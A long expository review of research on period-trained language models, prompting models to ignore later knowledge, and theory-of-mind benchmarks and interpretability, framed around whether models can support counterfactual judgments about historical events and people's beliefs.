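When asked about mistaken characters, even the larger models did worse than chance unless the question used a word such as "thinks". Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) found in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that this dependence emerges during pretraining. They attribute it to how people write: "Alex thinks" often appears when Alex is wrong, so the word hints at a mistake. They also searched OLMo 2's training data and found that the test passages were not in it.

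This is decent evidence that predicting text can produce some sensitivity to what other people believe, before any post-training. It doesn't show that stories are responsible, because later snapshots have trained on more text of every kind, including novels, forum arguments and computer code, and comparing snapshots alone can't separate their effects. The results also show why BERT is a poor model for testing this, since it was trained on far less text than even the Pythia models that stayed at chance.

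### Models that stop at a date

A period model is trained only on text from before a chosen date, so it should have no hindsight about anything later. By contrast, a modern model asked what might have happened in 1914 has already been trained on text describing what did happen.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on about 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and trial records.

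Selecting books by catalogue date doesn't exclude all modern text, because old books can contain later additions. Luo and colleagues therefore removed library stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and modern editors' credits. They also built the model's vocabulary of word fragments from the old text alone.

Modern influence can also enter such a model when developers turn it into a chatbot, because people or modern models usually write the example answers. Luo and colleagues required every example answer to use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". They were less strict about the questions and had a modern model write some of them.

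*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger period model, Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Its makers used conventional software to convert scanned pages into text because newer AI systems sometimes insert modern facts as they transcribe.

Luo and colleagues checked both models for leaks with a list of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They measured how improbable a one-line description of each event and its year was under each model. For TypewriterLM, the average was 1.24 bits per character-sized unit of text for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. For Talkie, the figures were 1.14 and 1.61. A modern model's decade-by-decade curve stayed comparatively flat. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work, but a few leaked events would hardly change the averages.

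So they also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. To pass the stricter version of this test, a model had to give the right year and a true fact that was not in the question. The better of TypewriterLM's two chatbot versions passed for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% is only limited evidence that the model hadn't absorbed later events, because it also failed to recall about 94% of the earlier ones. It could have absorbed plenty of later events and failed to recall those too. Talkie's result is stronger evidence, because its chatbot version passed for 34.5% of earlier events and, to the nearest tenth of a percent, none of the later ones.

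Some text from after the cutoff dates still leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a probable source, a report on the mineral resources of the United States. The report belongs to a series that began in 1882, and the catalogue may record only the first year of a series. An earlier version of the model generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of a congressional journal that started in 1789. In one run, Talkie generated a description of the New Deal of 1933.

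Leaked facts are easy to recognise, but Luo and colleagues point out that social values from after 1913 could leak in too, and that their tests would probably miss them. This may be the worse problem for judgments about people, since a model that knows nothing about 1918 could still have picked up later ideas about what a wife would put up with.

Period models are also weaker than modern ones in general ability. TypewriterLM got 43% of a set of easy school science questions right, while a smaller modern model, Qwen3-4B, got 77%. Some of this gap may come from the modern wording of such tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen's fell from 66% to 54% but stayed higher.

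### Who represents the past better

Before asking a model what might have happened in the past, it helps to know whether the model can represent what people thought at the time. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. It avoids famous authors because commercial models might have memorised their words. Each question comes with a description of who is supposed to be answering.

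One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and the right answer is the one the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers, taken from a British government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Other questions describe a character in a novel and ask for something the character might say.

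Underwood and colleagues scored models in two ways. With open models, they compared the probability the model gave to the real historical answer with the probabilities it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. This is difficult with commercial models, so they also had models write their own answers and had another AI compare these with the real ones. The table gives some results for each method, but the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

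| Method | Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing in a given voice | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | Talkie-1930, base version | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Answer likelihood | Talkie web, same size, modern text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Answer likelihood | Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Free writing | Talkie-1930, chatbot version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Free writing | GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
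| Free writing | GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The period model does much better than the modern models on likelihood, even against one more than five times its size, but much worse than the best commercial models in free writing. The gap in the "given voice" column is smaller than it looks, because Underwood and colleagues found that every ten points there adds only about five percentage points to the chance that a human reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. At that rate, a reader would choose GPT-6 Astra's answer over Talkie's about 69% of the time. Real historical answers averaged 90 on the same scale.

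The two methods suit different uses. A historian applying Niall Ferguson's rule, which admits only alternatives that people considered at the time, wants to know how likely a given opinion was in 1910. The probabilities matter for that, and Talkie is closer to being useful, although Underwood and colleagues say that no model they tested is good enough yet. A student who wants a plausible conversation with a Victorian will do better with a commercial model. Even the best commercial models tend to exaggerate whatever separates the past from the present, with too many thees and thous and women who are too pious. Someone living in the past would have had no reason to exaggerate those differences.

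Talkie does not represent a single moment in time either. Its chatbot version wrote prose that sounded about 13 years later than the requested date on average, compared with 4 years for GPT-6 Astra. Talkie's training text spans a long period, and the 1930 cutoff removes hindsight only about later events. If we ask Talkie how the American Civil War might have ended differently, it has already been trained on text about how the war ended, just as a modern model has.

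So far, researchers have tested period models more than they have asked them counterfactual questions. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study people living now. They had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk with either Talkie or the modern GPT-5.5, then predict how the model would complete moral sentences. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a job when her husband can support the household. Beforehand, both groups thought people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than now. Afterwards, the average gap they saw between then and now fell from 0.80 points on a seven-point scale to almost nothing in the Talkie group, but only from 0.61 to 0.54 in the GPT-5.5 group.

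The experiment shows that talking to a period model can change what people believe about the past, but not that the new belief is more accurate. Yakura and colleagues say that Talkie's answers do not establish what people in 1930 thought. They also say that no available model differs from a period model in its cutoff alone. GPT-5.5, for example, is also much better at conversation than Talkie, so the effect cannot be attributed to the cutoff alone. Comparisons with Talkie web have the same problem, since web pages differ from old books in much more than their date.

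### Telling a modern model what year it is

Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date would take far less work than changing its training text. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three models. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question was directly about something that changed after the date, such as who was president, but only about 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer without being mentioned. For example, a model told to know nothing after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. The models tended to say 2021, when the games took place after the pandemic delayed them.

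An instruction like this doesn't change the model's parameters. It can stop the model from mentioning the pandemic, but whatever connection training made between "Tokyo Olympics" and "2021" remains.

Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stayed at around 20% or below. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that telling an ordinary model to think step by step can lower its accuracy. On a filtered set of the same questions, GPT-4o answered 50% correctly with the plain instruction and 25% when also told to think step by step. They suspect that the extra steps bring up facts from after the cutoff. When GPT-4o first restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates, it reached 66%. The best result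 for any of their three models was 71%. None of these was among the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

But a higher score wouldn't settle the question. In the original version of the test, each indirect question had two possible answers, the real one and the one that fitted the cutoff, and a model succeeded by switching from the first to the second. A model can do that by using hindsight to rule out what actually happened. That method doesn't work for estimating how likely a general European war looked in 1913. A modern model can lower its estimate to correct for hindsight, but it has no good way of working out how much to lower it.

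Naming a year in the prompt doesn't do much for fiction either. For *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) had GPT models write 3,800 opening chapters of novels. The prompts for 1,200 of the chapters aimed at literary prizes named a year between 2005 and 2016. These chapters were no more similar to one another than to chapters written without a date. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the real prize-nominated novels Wilkens used for comparison barely changed over the same period, so there was little change for the models to imitate.

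Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) describes similar difficulties in one scholar's attempt at "experimental history". It also reports that the model's safety training interfered when the scholar asked for writing from the 1920s, because people in that decade were often more openly racist than a modern chatbot is allowed to be. Such a model could badly misrepresent how they would have reacted to, say, a mixed marriage. Its account might still be believable, and the article warns against mistaking believability for accuracy.

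### Leaving out a single event

Wilkens imagines more ambitious experiments on what science fiction would have been like without Ursula Le Guin, or how American novels would have developed around 2008 without the financial crisis. In principle, one could train one model on a body of text and another on the same text without Le Guin, then compare the stories they write.

Removing her after training would be cheaper, but the methods Wilkens reviews, from 2022 to 2024, are not good enough. Some edit individual facts, even thousands at a time, but an author's influence on a genre is not a list of facts. Others try to make a model unlearn a whole subject. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich largely removed Harry Potter from a model with 7 billion parameters in about an hour of computing. But on a benchmark published the following year, no existing method left a model behaving as if it had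 never learned the material to be removed.

That standard is right for removing hindsight, but even a model that met it would not represent a world without Harry Potter, because the training text would still include the books that J. K. Rowling's success encouraged others to write. Similarly, a model could lose its knowledge of the pandemic but still know about the offices it emptied. In Pearl's terms, unlearning changes the premise without using the altered equations to work out what follows.

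Training the second model from scratch doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose we want to know what Britain would have been like in 1930 without the First World War. We train one model on everything published up to 1930, and a second on the same text with the war removed. If we remove only the documents that mention the war, the second model will still learn from text about widows, missing sons and an Austrian empire that has disappeared for no stated reason, and may infer much of what happened. If we also remove everything the war affected, hardly anything written after 1914 will be left, so the second model will be another TypewriterLM.

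Neither version contains the books that people would have written in the 1920s if there had been no war, because nobody wrote them. So the second model has no descriptions of such a decade to repeat and can only extrapolate from the text it was trained on. We wanted to find out whether it can do that sensibly.

The pair could still show that text about the war changes what a model predicts about how far people trust their governments. We would know this if the two models' answers differed by more than answers from repeated training runs on the same text do. That would be an experimental result, but about language models rather than Britain.

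A period model could also help without removing anything else from its training text. Luo and colleagues suggest giving such models news of "future" events and seeing how they react. We could tell a 1913 model that someone has shot the heir to the Austrian throne, ask for the chance of a general war within three months, and do the same for hundreds of other events whose outcomes we know. If outcomes it gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, we would have some reason to trust its forecast when we told it that the assassin had missed. That reason would be limited, because a model that is reliable about the kinds of event that really occurred can still be unreliable about the kinds that did not. TypewriterLM, at least, may be too weak to pass even the test on real events.

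Smaller events are easier to remove cleanly from the training text. If we left out an obscure novelist whom nobody imitated, we would have to remove few later texts. But models trained with and without the novelist's work would probably write much the same stories, and any difference between them could easily be smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical text.

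## Inferring what people believe and want

A woman stays away from her brother's wedding because she thinks he doesn't want her there. He does, but he sent the invitation to her old address. Would she have come if he had called her?

To answer, we have to work out what she believed, what she would have concluded from the call, and whether she wanted to go. A friendly call might have been enough. If she suspected that their mother had made him ring, it might have hurt her more than silence did. If she was secretly glad of an excuse not to go, it might have made no difference.

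Most counterfactuals about people depend on somebody's mind in this way. In Pearl's procedure, the woman's beliefs and wishes are among the hidden conditions that we infer from what happened, and we then predict how the call would have changed them. A model that can't infer her actual beliefs is unlikely to predict how they would have changed. Tests of theory of mind are therefore a useful check on the first step. They are only a partial check, because most of them concern a character's actual beliefs, and many are about where somebody left an object.

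### Sally, Anne and a transparent bag

The best-known false-belief task comes from psychologists' work with children. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses a version in which Sally puts a toy on top of a bed and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne hides the toy under the bed. The test-taker must say where Sally will look first when she comes back.

To predict where Sally will look for the toy, we have to keep track of both where it is and where she last saw it. These are the same place until Anne moves the toy from the top of the bed to underneath it while Sally is away. Sally doesn't know the toy has moved, so she will look on top of the bed. Children under about four and a half tend to say that she will look under it, where the toy really is.

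A language model could answer correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. The story is famous, and in its usual form the answer is the place where the object started, so a model could have learned that rule instead. Researchers try to detect this by changing a detail that alters the right answer.

For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote a version with a transparent container. Adu puts a flower in a clear plastic bag of water and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves for a swimming class. Adu comes home and enters the room, not knowing what happened there. The question is where he will look for the flower.

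The reasoning starts as it did for Sally. Adu last saw the flower in the bag, and he was out when Lin moved it. But Adu can see into both containers as he walks in. He will see that the bag holds only water and the flower is in the aquarium, so he will look in the aquarium. A model that follows the familiar plot will stop before this step and answer "the bag".

### The argument over emergence, 2023 to 2024

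In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on 40 specially written false-belief tasks. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that he suggested from the results that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in the models. On this view, the models learned it as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist, replied the same year with small alterations, like the transparent container, that made a version of GPT-3 fail. He concluded that the model had no real grasp of the principle behind the tasks. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then ran a broader set of stress tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. *ToMBench* (2024) also uses the name Clever Hans for models that rely on accidental patterns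 in the questions.

*FANToM* (2023) reported that in early studies models had not reached human level across a range of tests, although worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five kinds of task. Researchers now cite their study, among others, as evidence that the leading models of the time could pass classic false-belief tests.

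*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest scores of this period. Its program, ExploreToM, builds stories designed to make a particular model fail. Each story is a sequence of permitted actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or passing on news. After each action, the program updates the facts and every character's beliefs, so it can work out the right answers without using a language model. In some stories, a character watches in secret or misses what happens because a phone distracts them. The program tries different sequences of actions, checks how well the target model answers questions about each unfinished story, and favours the stories on which the model does badly.

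Sclar and colleagues generated 90 stories in each of 18 settings and asked language models what individual characters believed about the facts. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77% across the settings. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ranged from 0% to 75%.

The 0% and 9% are scores on kinds of question chosen because a model tended to fail them, so they don't mean that these models were nearly always wrong about people's beliefs. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 1,066 ExploreToM questions, and it got 67% right. That isn't impressive, because a model with only half a billion parameters got 61% on the same questions without special training. Lu and colleagues also found that the yes-or-no questions in the ExploreToM data were highly biased, so a model may get many of them right by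 guessing.

ExploreToM showed that strong models of 2024 consistently got some short, logically simple stories wrong. Sclar and colleagues also found that the models often lost track of plain facts, such as where an object was. Some of the models' apparent failures to understand people may therefore have been failures to follow the story.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models ought to do better on these stories because their written reasoning can include who saw what. De Haan and colleagues tested four of them (Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini), as well as Claude with its reasoning switched off. On ordinary Sally-Anne stories, all of them got full marks except Grok, which once mixed up what two characters knew.

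For the altered stories, the researchers wrote eight new passages based on Ullman's principles, because Ullman's original passages are public and may be in newer models' training data. They reported scores for seven. Each passage had two questions, and an answer could earn half marks if it came close or if the model corrected it when asked why. On five of the seven passages, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% without it. The other three reasoning models got between 85% and 90%.

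In one of these five, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label on it, and then reads the words "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory of filling it. When the researchers asked why, Claude reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had written the label himself.

Only GPT-5 scored any marks on the remaining two passages, getting half marks on the one about Adu's transparent bag. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where Adu can see it as soon as he comes in. Every model scored zero on this passage, which Claude's summary of its reasoning described as a classic false-belief task.

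De Haan and colleagues suspect that these two passages require a mental picture of the room. But the reasoning models did almost perfectly on a passage about a shoe box made of see-through cardboard, so transparency can't be the whole problem. That passage states that you can see what is inside, whereas the reader has to work this out in Adu's. Without a hint, the models may be bad at working out what a character would see. The questions are also slightly unfair because they stress that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might lead some people to answer "the bag" too. De Haan and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

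So on a small number of questions, reasoning models mostly handle the alterations that made GPT-3 fail. A larger set of results is less favorable. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded collection of Sally-Anne-style stories. The questions cover both characters who are mistaken and characters who are right. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

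| Model | Character is mistaken (%) | Character is right (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |

Extra reasoning effort made o3-mini much better when the character was mistaken and worse by the same amount when the character was right, so its average hardly changed. We would expect this if reasoning mainly made the model more likely to assume a trick. OpenAI's o1 fits this explanation less well, since its score on correct beliefs rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort while its score on mistaken beliefs stayed close to perfect. But 49% is still far below GPT-4o's 80.5% on correct beliefs.

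These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may not have this tendency. If they do, it would distort their judgment of real cases. People are usually right about ordinary matters, such as whether a brother is angry with them. A model that infers misunderstandings where there are none would be too confident that a phone call would have put things right.

The same reprinted scores show one clear benefit of reasoning, on *FANToM*, which uses conversations where some characters miss part of what the others say. By its strictest measure, a model gets credit for a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly. GPT-4o did this for 11% of the sets and o1-preview for 44%. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning makes models more reliable at something they could already do, rather than giving them a new ability. Their evidence is indirect, because Claude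 with its reasoning switched off is not the same as Claude before it was trained to reason. If they are right, the ability comes from earlier training, and text about people remains a plausible source of it.

### Stories that no model has read

Researchers can guard against contamination by altering a famous story, or by generating new stories by machine so that no model can have seen them. Getachew and Saparov generate stories with a program called StorySim, which fixes a few key events, such as two characters meeting and one of them later moving to another room, and fills in the rest at random.

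The researchers first used StorySim to copy the Sally-Anne plot exactly, in a story of five events. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both got 100%. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 got 75% and R1 got 87%. Familiarity with the plot probably explains some of the difference, though random stories may also be harder to follow. Twelve students new to the task averaged 96% on 50 StorySim examples each.

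A harder experiment used 100 stories of 100 events each. The main question was about a belief within a belief, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. For comparison, Getachew and Saparov also asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her, which has the same right answer but doesn't mention what anyone thinks. Every model did better on this second question, most by a wide margin. In runs from the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4 beat the much older GPT-4 on the belief question by only nine percentage points.

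This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder beliefs are than facts. The factual question identifies the relevant event, but the model has to find that event itself to answer the belief question, which is much of the difficulty. Many of the other failures that Getachew and Saparov examined had little to do with misreading people. GPT-4 often declined to answer a nested question because it had too little information, and R1 often ran out of space while writing out its reasoning. When models named a wrong place, it was often the first place where the characters had met.

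Contamination explains only part of the early success. GPT-4 and R1 got most of the short random stories right, and some versions of OLMo 2 beat chance on passages that were not in their training data. Newer models do more than repeat memorized answers to the Sally-Anne test, but they are still unreliable when the story is long and the beliefs are nested.

CogToM, a benchmark by Tong and colleagues, addresses a different worry, that models do well only on the few commonly used kinds of task. It has 8,513 questions covering 46 kinds of task, most of them adapted from psychology. GPT-5.1 drafted many of the questions, and 49 people helped check them. Twenty-two models then answered the questions by choosing one of four options, without writing out any reasoning. The Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, and the best models of late 2025 scored above 80%.

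Average scores fell between 90% and 100% on tasks from earlier benchmarks, but they varied much more on the tasks Tong and colleagues added. One of these, inspired by the parable of the blind men and the elephant, tests whether a model understands that someone who relies on a single sense can get the wrong idea of an object. The average score on this task was about 50%.

The models scored lowest on perception, which includes working out what a scene looks like from where somebody else is standing. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This fits the failures on Adu's flower. The weakness also matters outside the laboratory, because what people would have done often depends on what they would have seen or overheard. The models had to answer immediately, so reasoning might raise these scores a good deal, but it didn't help much with Adu's flower.

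### Learning the test

A model can do well on new stories by using a trick if those stories are built the same way as the ones it trained on. Lu and colleagues investigated this by training small versions of Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 theory-of-mind examples. They rewarded some models for giving a correct answer in the right format after writing out their reasoning, and trained others directly on the correct answers.

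The rewards raised scores substantially. On questions with four levels of nesting, one more than any in the training examples, the smallest model went from 24% to 86%. But the smaller models' written reasoning shrank. The version with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 41% to 79% on one benchmark while its responses became 88% shorter. Models trained only on answers, with no reasoning, usually did as well or better.

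These models had evidently learned something about how the stories are put together, and a rule that depends on a story's layout isn't much use for judging something like a marriage. Their scores fell when Lu and colleagues tested them on ExploreToM stories that had been rewritten from bare lists of events into natural prose. The smallest reward-trained model dropped from 93% to 73%, and the best of the models trained on answers dropped from 96% to 78%.

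One reply to this critique is that it doesn't apply equally to every model. A 7-billion-parameter model kept writing full explanations that tracked what each character knew. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini those explanations with the conclusions removed, it outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on the hardest questions. So the explanations contained information about the characters' beliefs.

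Second, Lu and colleagues trained their models on the kind of question they were testing. Developers have mostly rewarded general reasoning models for solving problems in areas like mathematics and programming, which wouldn't teach a model the layout of Sally-Anne stories. The critique is therefore weaker for those models, though they could have picked up similar rules in pretraining. Their written reasoning can't show whether they rely on such rules, because it doesn't always reflect how they reached an answer, so some researchers look for signs of belief tracking inside the network.

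### Naming a belief and using it

Most of these tests only require the model to identify what somebody believes. To predict what the woman would have done about the wedding, the model must also use her belief. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested the two abilities separately, with 1,147 very short stories.

In one story from Gu and colleagues, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Three people checked each story, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed that everything made sense.

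All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, got more than 95% of the awareness questions right. GPT-5 and several other strong models scored at least 30% lower on the behaviour questions. Only o1-preview passed 80%, with a score of 84%. Some smaller models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini scored 93% on awareness, 41% on behaviour and 22% on whether the behaviour was reasonable.

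These low scores are revealing because of how Gu and colleagues wrote the wrong answers. For each story, they wrote one action that the character would take without the hidden information and another that the character would take if aware of it. The second is a counterfactual, and it is the wrong answer to the behaviour question. A model that predicts that Mary will report the mould has correctly described what she would have done if she had known about it. It apparently gets her actual behaviour wrong because its input mentions the mould.

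The third question is more open to dispute, because someone could say that buying mouldy chips wasn't reasonable and mean only that it turned out badly. But Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent than models across the three questions, so the wording can't easily explain the whole gap. The same confusion could distort judgments of blame, since we don't usually blame people for failing to act on what they couldn't have known.

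Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a more general version of this complaint. They call existing theory-of-mind benchmarks broken because those benchmarks measure "literal" theory of mind, while we usually care about "functional" theory of mind. If a model is playing rock, paper, scissors against someone who always plays rock, predicting rock shows literal theory of mind, and responding with paper shows functional theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games against very simple partners, and found that models could be good at either kind and poor at the other.

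The best reply so far comes from Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They reversed the usual test by telling a model which beliefs to produce and letting it move people and objects to produce them. For example, to make Olivia falsely believe that a clock is in a cupboard, the model could let her see it there, send her out of the room, and then move the clock. The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception, and some required several beliefs at once or beliefs about other people's beliefs.

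GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, 40 people recruited online who had first passed two simple versions of the task. On false-belief tasks, GPT-5 did about as well when it had to act as when it only had to answer questions about the same beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding at these tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act. People's performance varied less from one setting to another than any model's did.

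This largely answers Riemer and colleagues, at least for GPT-5 and tasks of this size, but not Gu and colleagues, whose behaviour questions GPT-5 handled badly. The most likely explanation is that Slater and colleagues' instructions state which beliefs matter, whereas the story about Mary never mentions what she knows. OLMo 2 had a similar weakness. It did worse than chance on mistaken characters unless the question used a word such as "thinks". So a model may use a belief correctly when told that it matters, yet fail to identify it as important without being told. Questions about what someone would have done rarely include such a hint. For example, "Would she have come if he had telephoned?" doesn't mention her belief that he didn't want her there.

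Games in which two players have to coordinate can also test whether a model uses its inferences. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. The obvious choice in such a game is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, and it depends on what each player knows about the other. For example, a surgeon and a chef might have to choose from "scalpel", "oven", "knife" and "time".

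- If each knows the other's job, both should choose "knife", which suits both of them.
- If only the surgeon knows the other's job, and both are aware of this, the surgeon should choose "oven". The chef has no reason to think of scalpels, and can expect the surgeon to realise that.
- If neither knows the other's job, both should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match nearly every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the others did so in only 20% to 30% of games, usually because the informed player didn't account for what the other player didn't know. This is much the same mistake as expecting Mary to report the mould. In the third situation, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games when prompted to consider what the other player knew. Without that reminder, they almost never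 succeeded, and even Gemini struggled.

Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models can meet these demands, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only large frontier model they tested. The others were lightweight or had at most 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it, since it later had to match words it had chosen itself. It graded the written reasoning too, but the matches could be counted without a grader.

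All these games and stories are much simpler than a real quarrel. *ZenGen* (2026) argues that tests should also check whether a model can use what it infers about people to calm a conflict, build trust or spot a deception, while allowing for power and competing social norms. Its benchmark, SoMBench, has 71 kinds of task intended to cover this range. Such a test would come closer to measuring the skills a family adviser needs. It would also be harder to mark, because the question of how to calm a conflict, unlike the question of where Sally will look, often has no agreed right answer.

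### Wants are harder than beliefs

Knowing what the woman believed about the wedding would tell us little if we didn't know whether she wanted to go. Models seem to be worse at inferring what people want than what they believe. De Haan and colleagues reproduce models' scores on questions about what a character at home believes and what the character's goal is. OpenAI's o1-preview got 96% of the belief questions right and 51% of the goal questions. GPT-4o got 75% and 40%. No model in the comparison did better than about 60% on goals.

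StorySim supports the same conclusion. Getachew and Saparov compared models on four kinds of task, and every model scored lowest on the one that involved reasoning about goals. CogToM's results are more mixed. Most models scored between 80% and 95% overall on questions about desires, but models averaged about 95% on a task about people who want different things and only about 60% on one about subjective preferences.

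These results are a poor sign for counterfactual judgment, because people often don't say what they want and we have to infer it from what they do. The woman's failure to ring her brother could mean that she was hurt or that she was relieved. To tell which, we need evidence from the rest of her life, such as whether she had skipped other family occasions.

*MovieGraph-ToM*, by Wei, Ni and colleagues, tests models on about 65,000 questions built from 30 feature films. For each question, the models received the relevant part of the script and up to five still images. They did badly on multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong answers, and often couldn't coherently explain answers they had got right. Their performance was steadier when they were told to suppose that an earlier answer had been different and to continue from there.

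The failure to explain would be worrying, since we can judge only the explanation when a wedding is long past. But the scoring may exaggerate the failure. Wei and colleagues scored each written answer by combining another model's verdict (70%) with a measure of how closely the wording matched a reference answer (30%). Answers needed at least 0.7 to pass. If the judging model gave an explanation 0.95 out of 1, but its wording differed enough from the reference to score only 0.1, it would fail with a total of 0.695.

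## How a model keeps track of a character's beliefs

Researchers can't tell from test scores alone whether a model answered by tracking what Sally saw or by remembering how such stories go. With open models, they can also examine the numbers the network computes to produce its answer.

A language model breaks text into tokens. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the numbers at the final token determine what the model writes next.

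Researchers can study these numbers by probing, which means training a simple classifier to read some fact from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two models with about 7 billion parameters. Probes trained on the activity of the attention heads could recover both what the main character believed and what was true in the story. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that takes video as input.

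A probe shows that information about a character's beliefs is present in the model, but the model might never use it. Researchers test whether it does with a method called patching. They run the model on two stories, save its activity at some point in one run, and insert that activity at the same point in the other run. If the model's answer changes as their theory predicts, the activity at that point helps to produce the answer.

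### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used patching to work out how models answer questions about simple stories (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025). In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Nobody can see through either container. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".

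The researchers mainly studied Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. They think it reaches the answer like this:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. It copies the labels for the character and container to the token for the drink. The activity at "coffee" now carries the labels "second character", "second container" and "second drink".
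3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their labels to the final token. Attention heads find the earlier token with matching labels and bring back "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
4. Attention heads use "second drink" to find the right token again, and this time they bring back "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the last two steps a lookback. A lookback needs two copies of a label, one stored beside the information and the other where the model will need that information. They suggest that models learn to use lookbacks because a model processes a story before reaching the question. Labels let the model find any detail later without working out every possible answer in advance.

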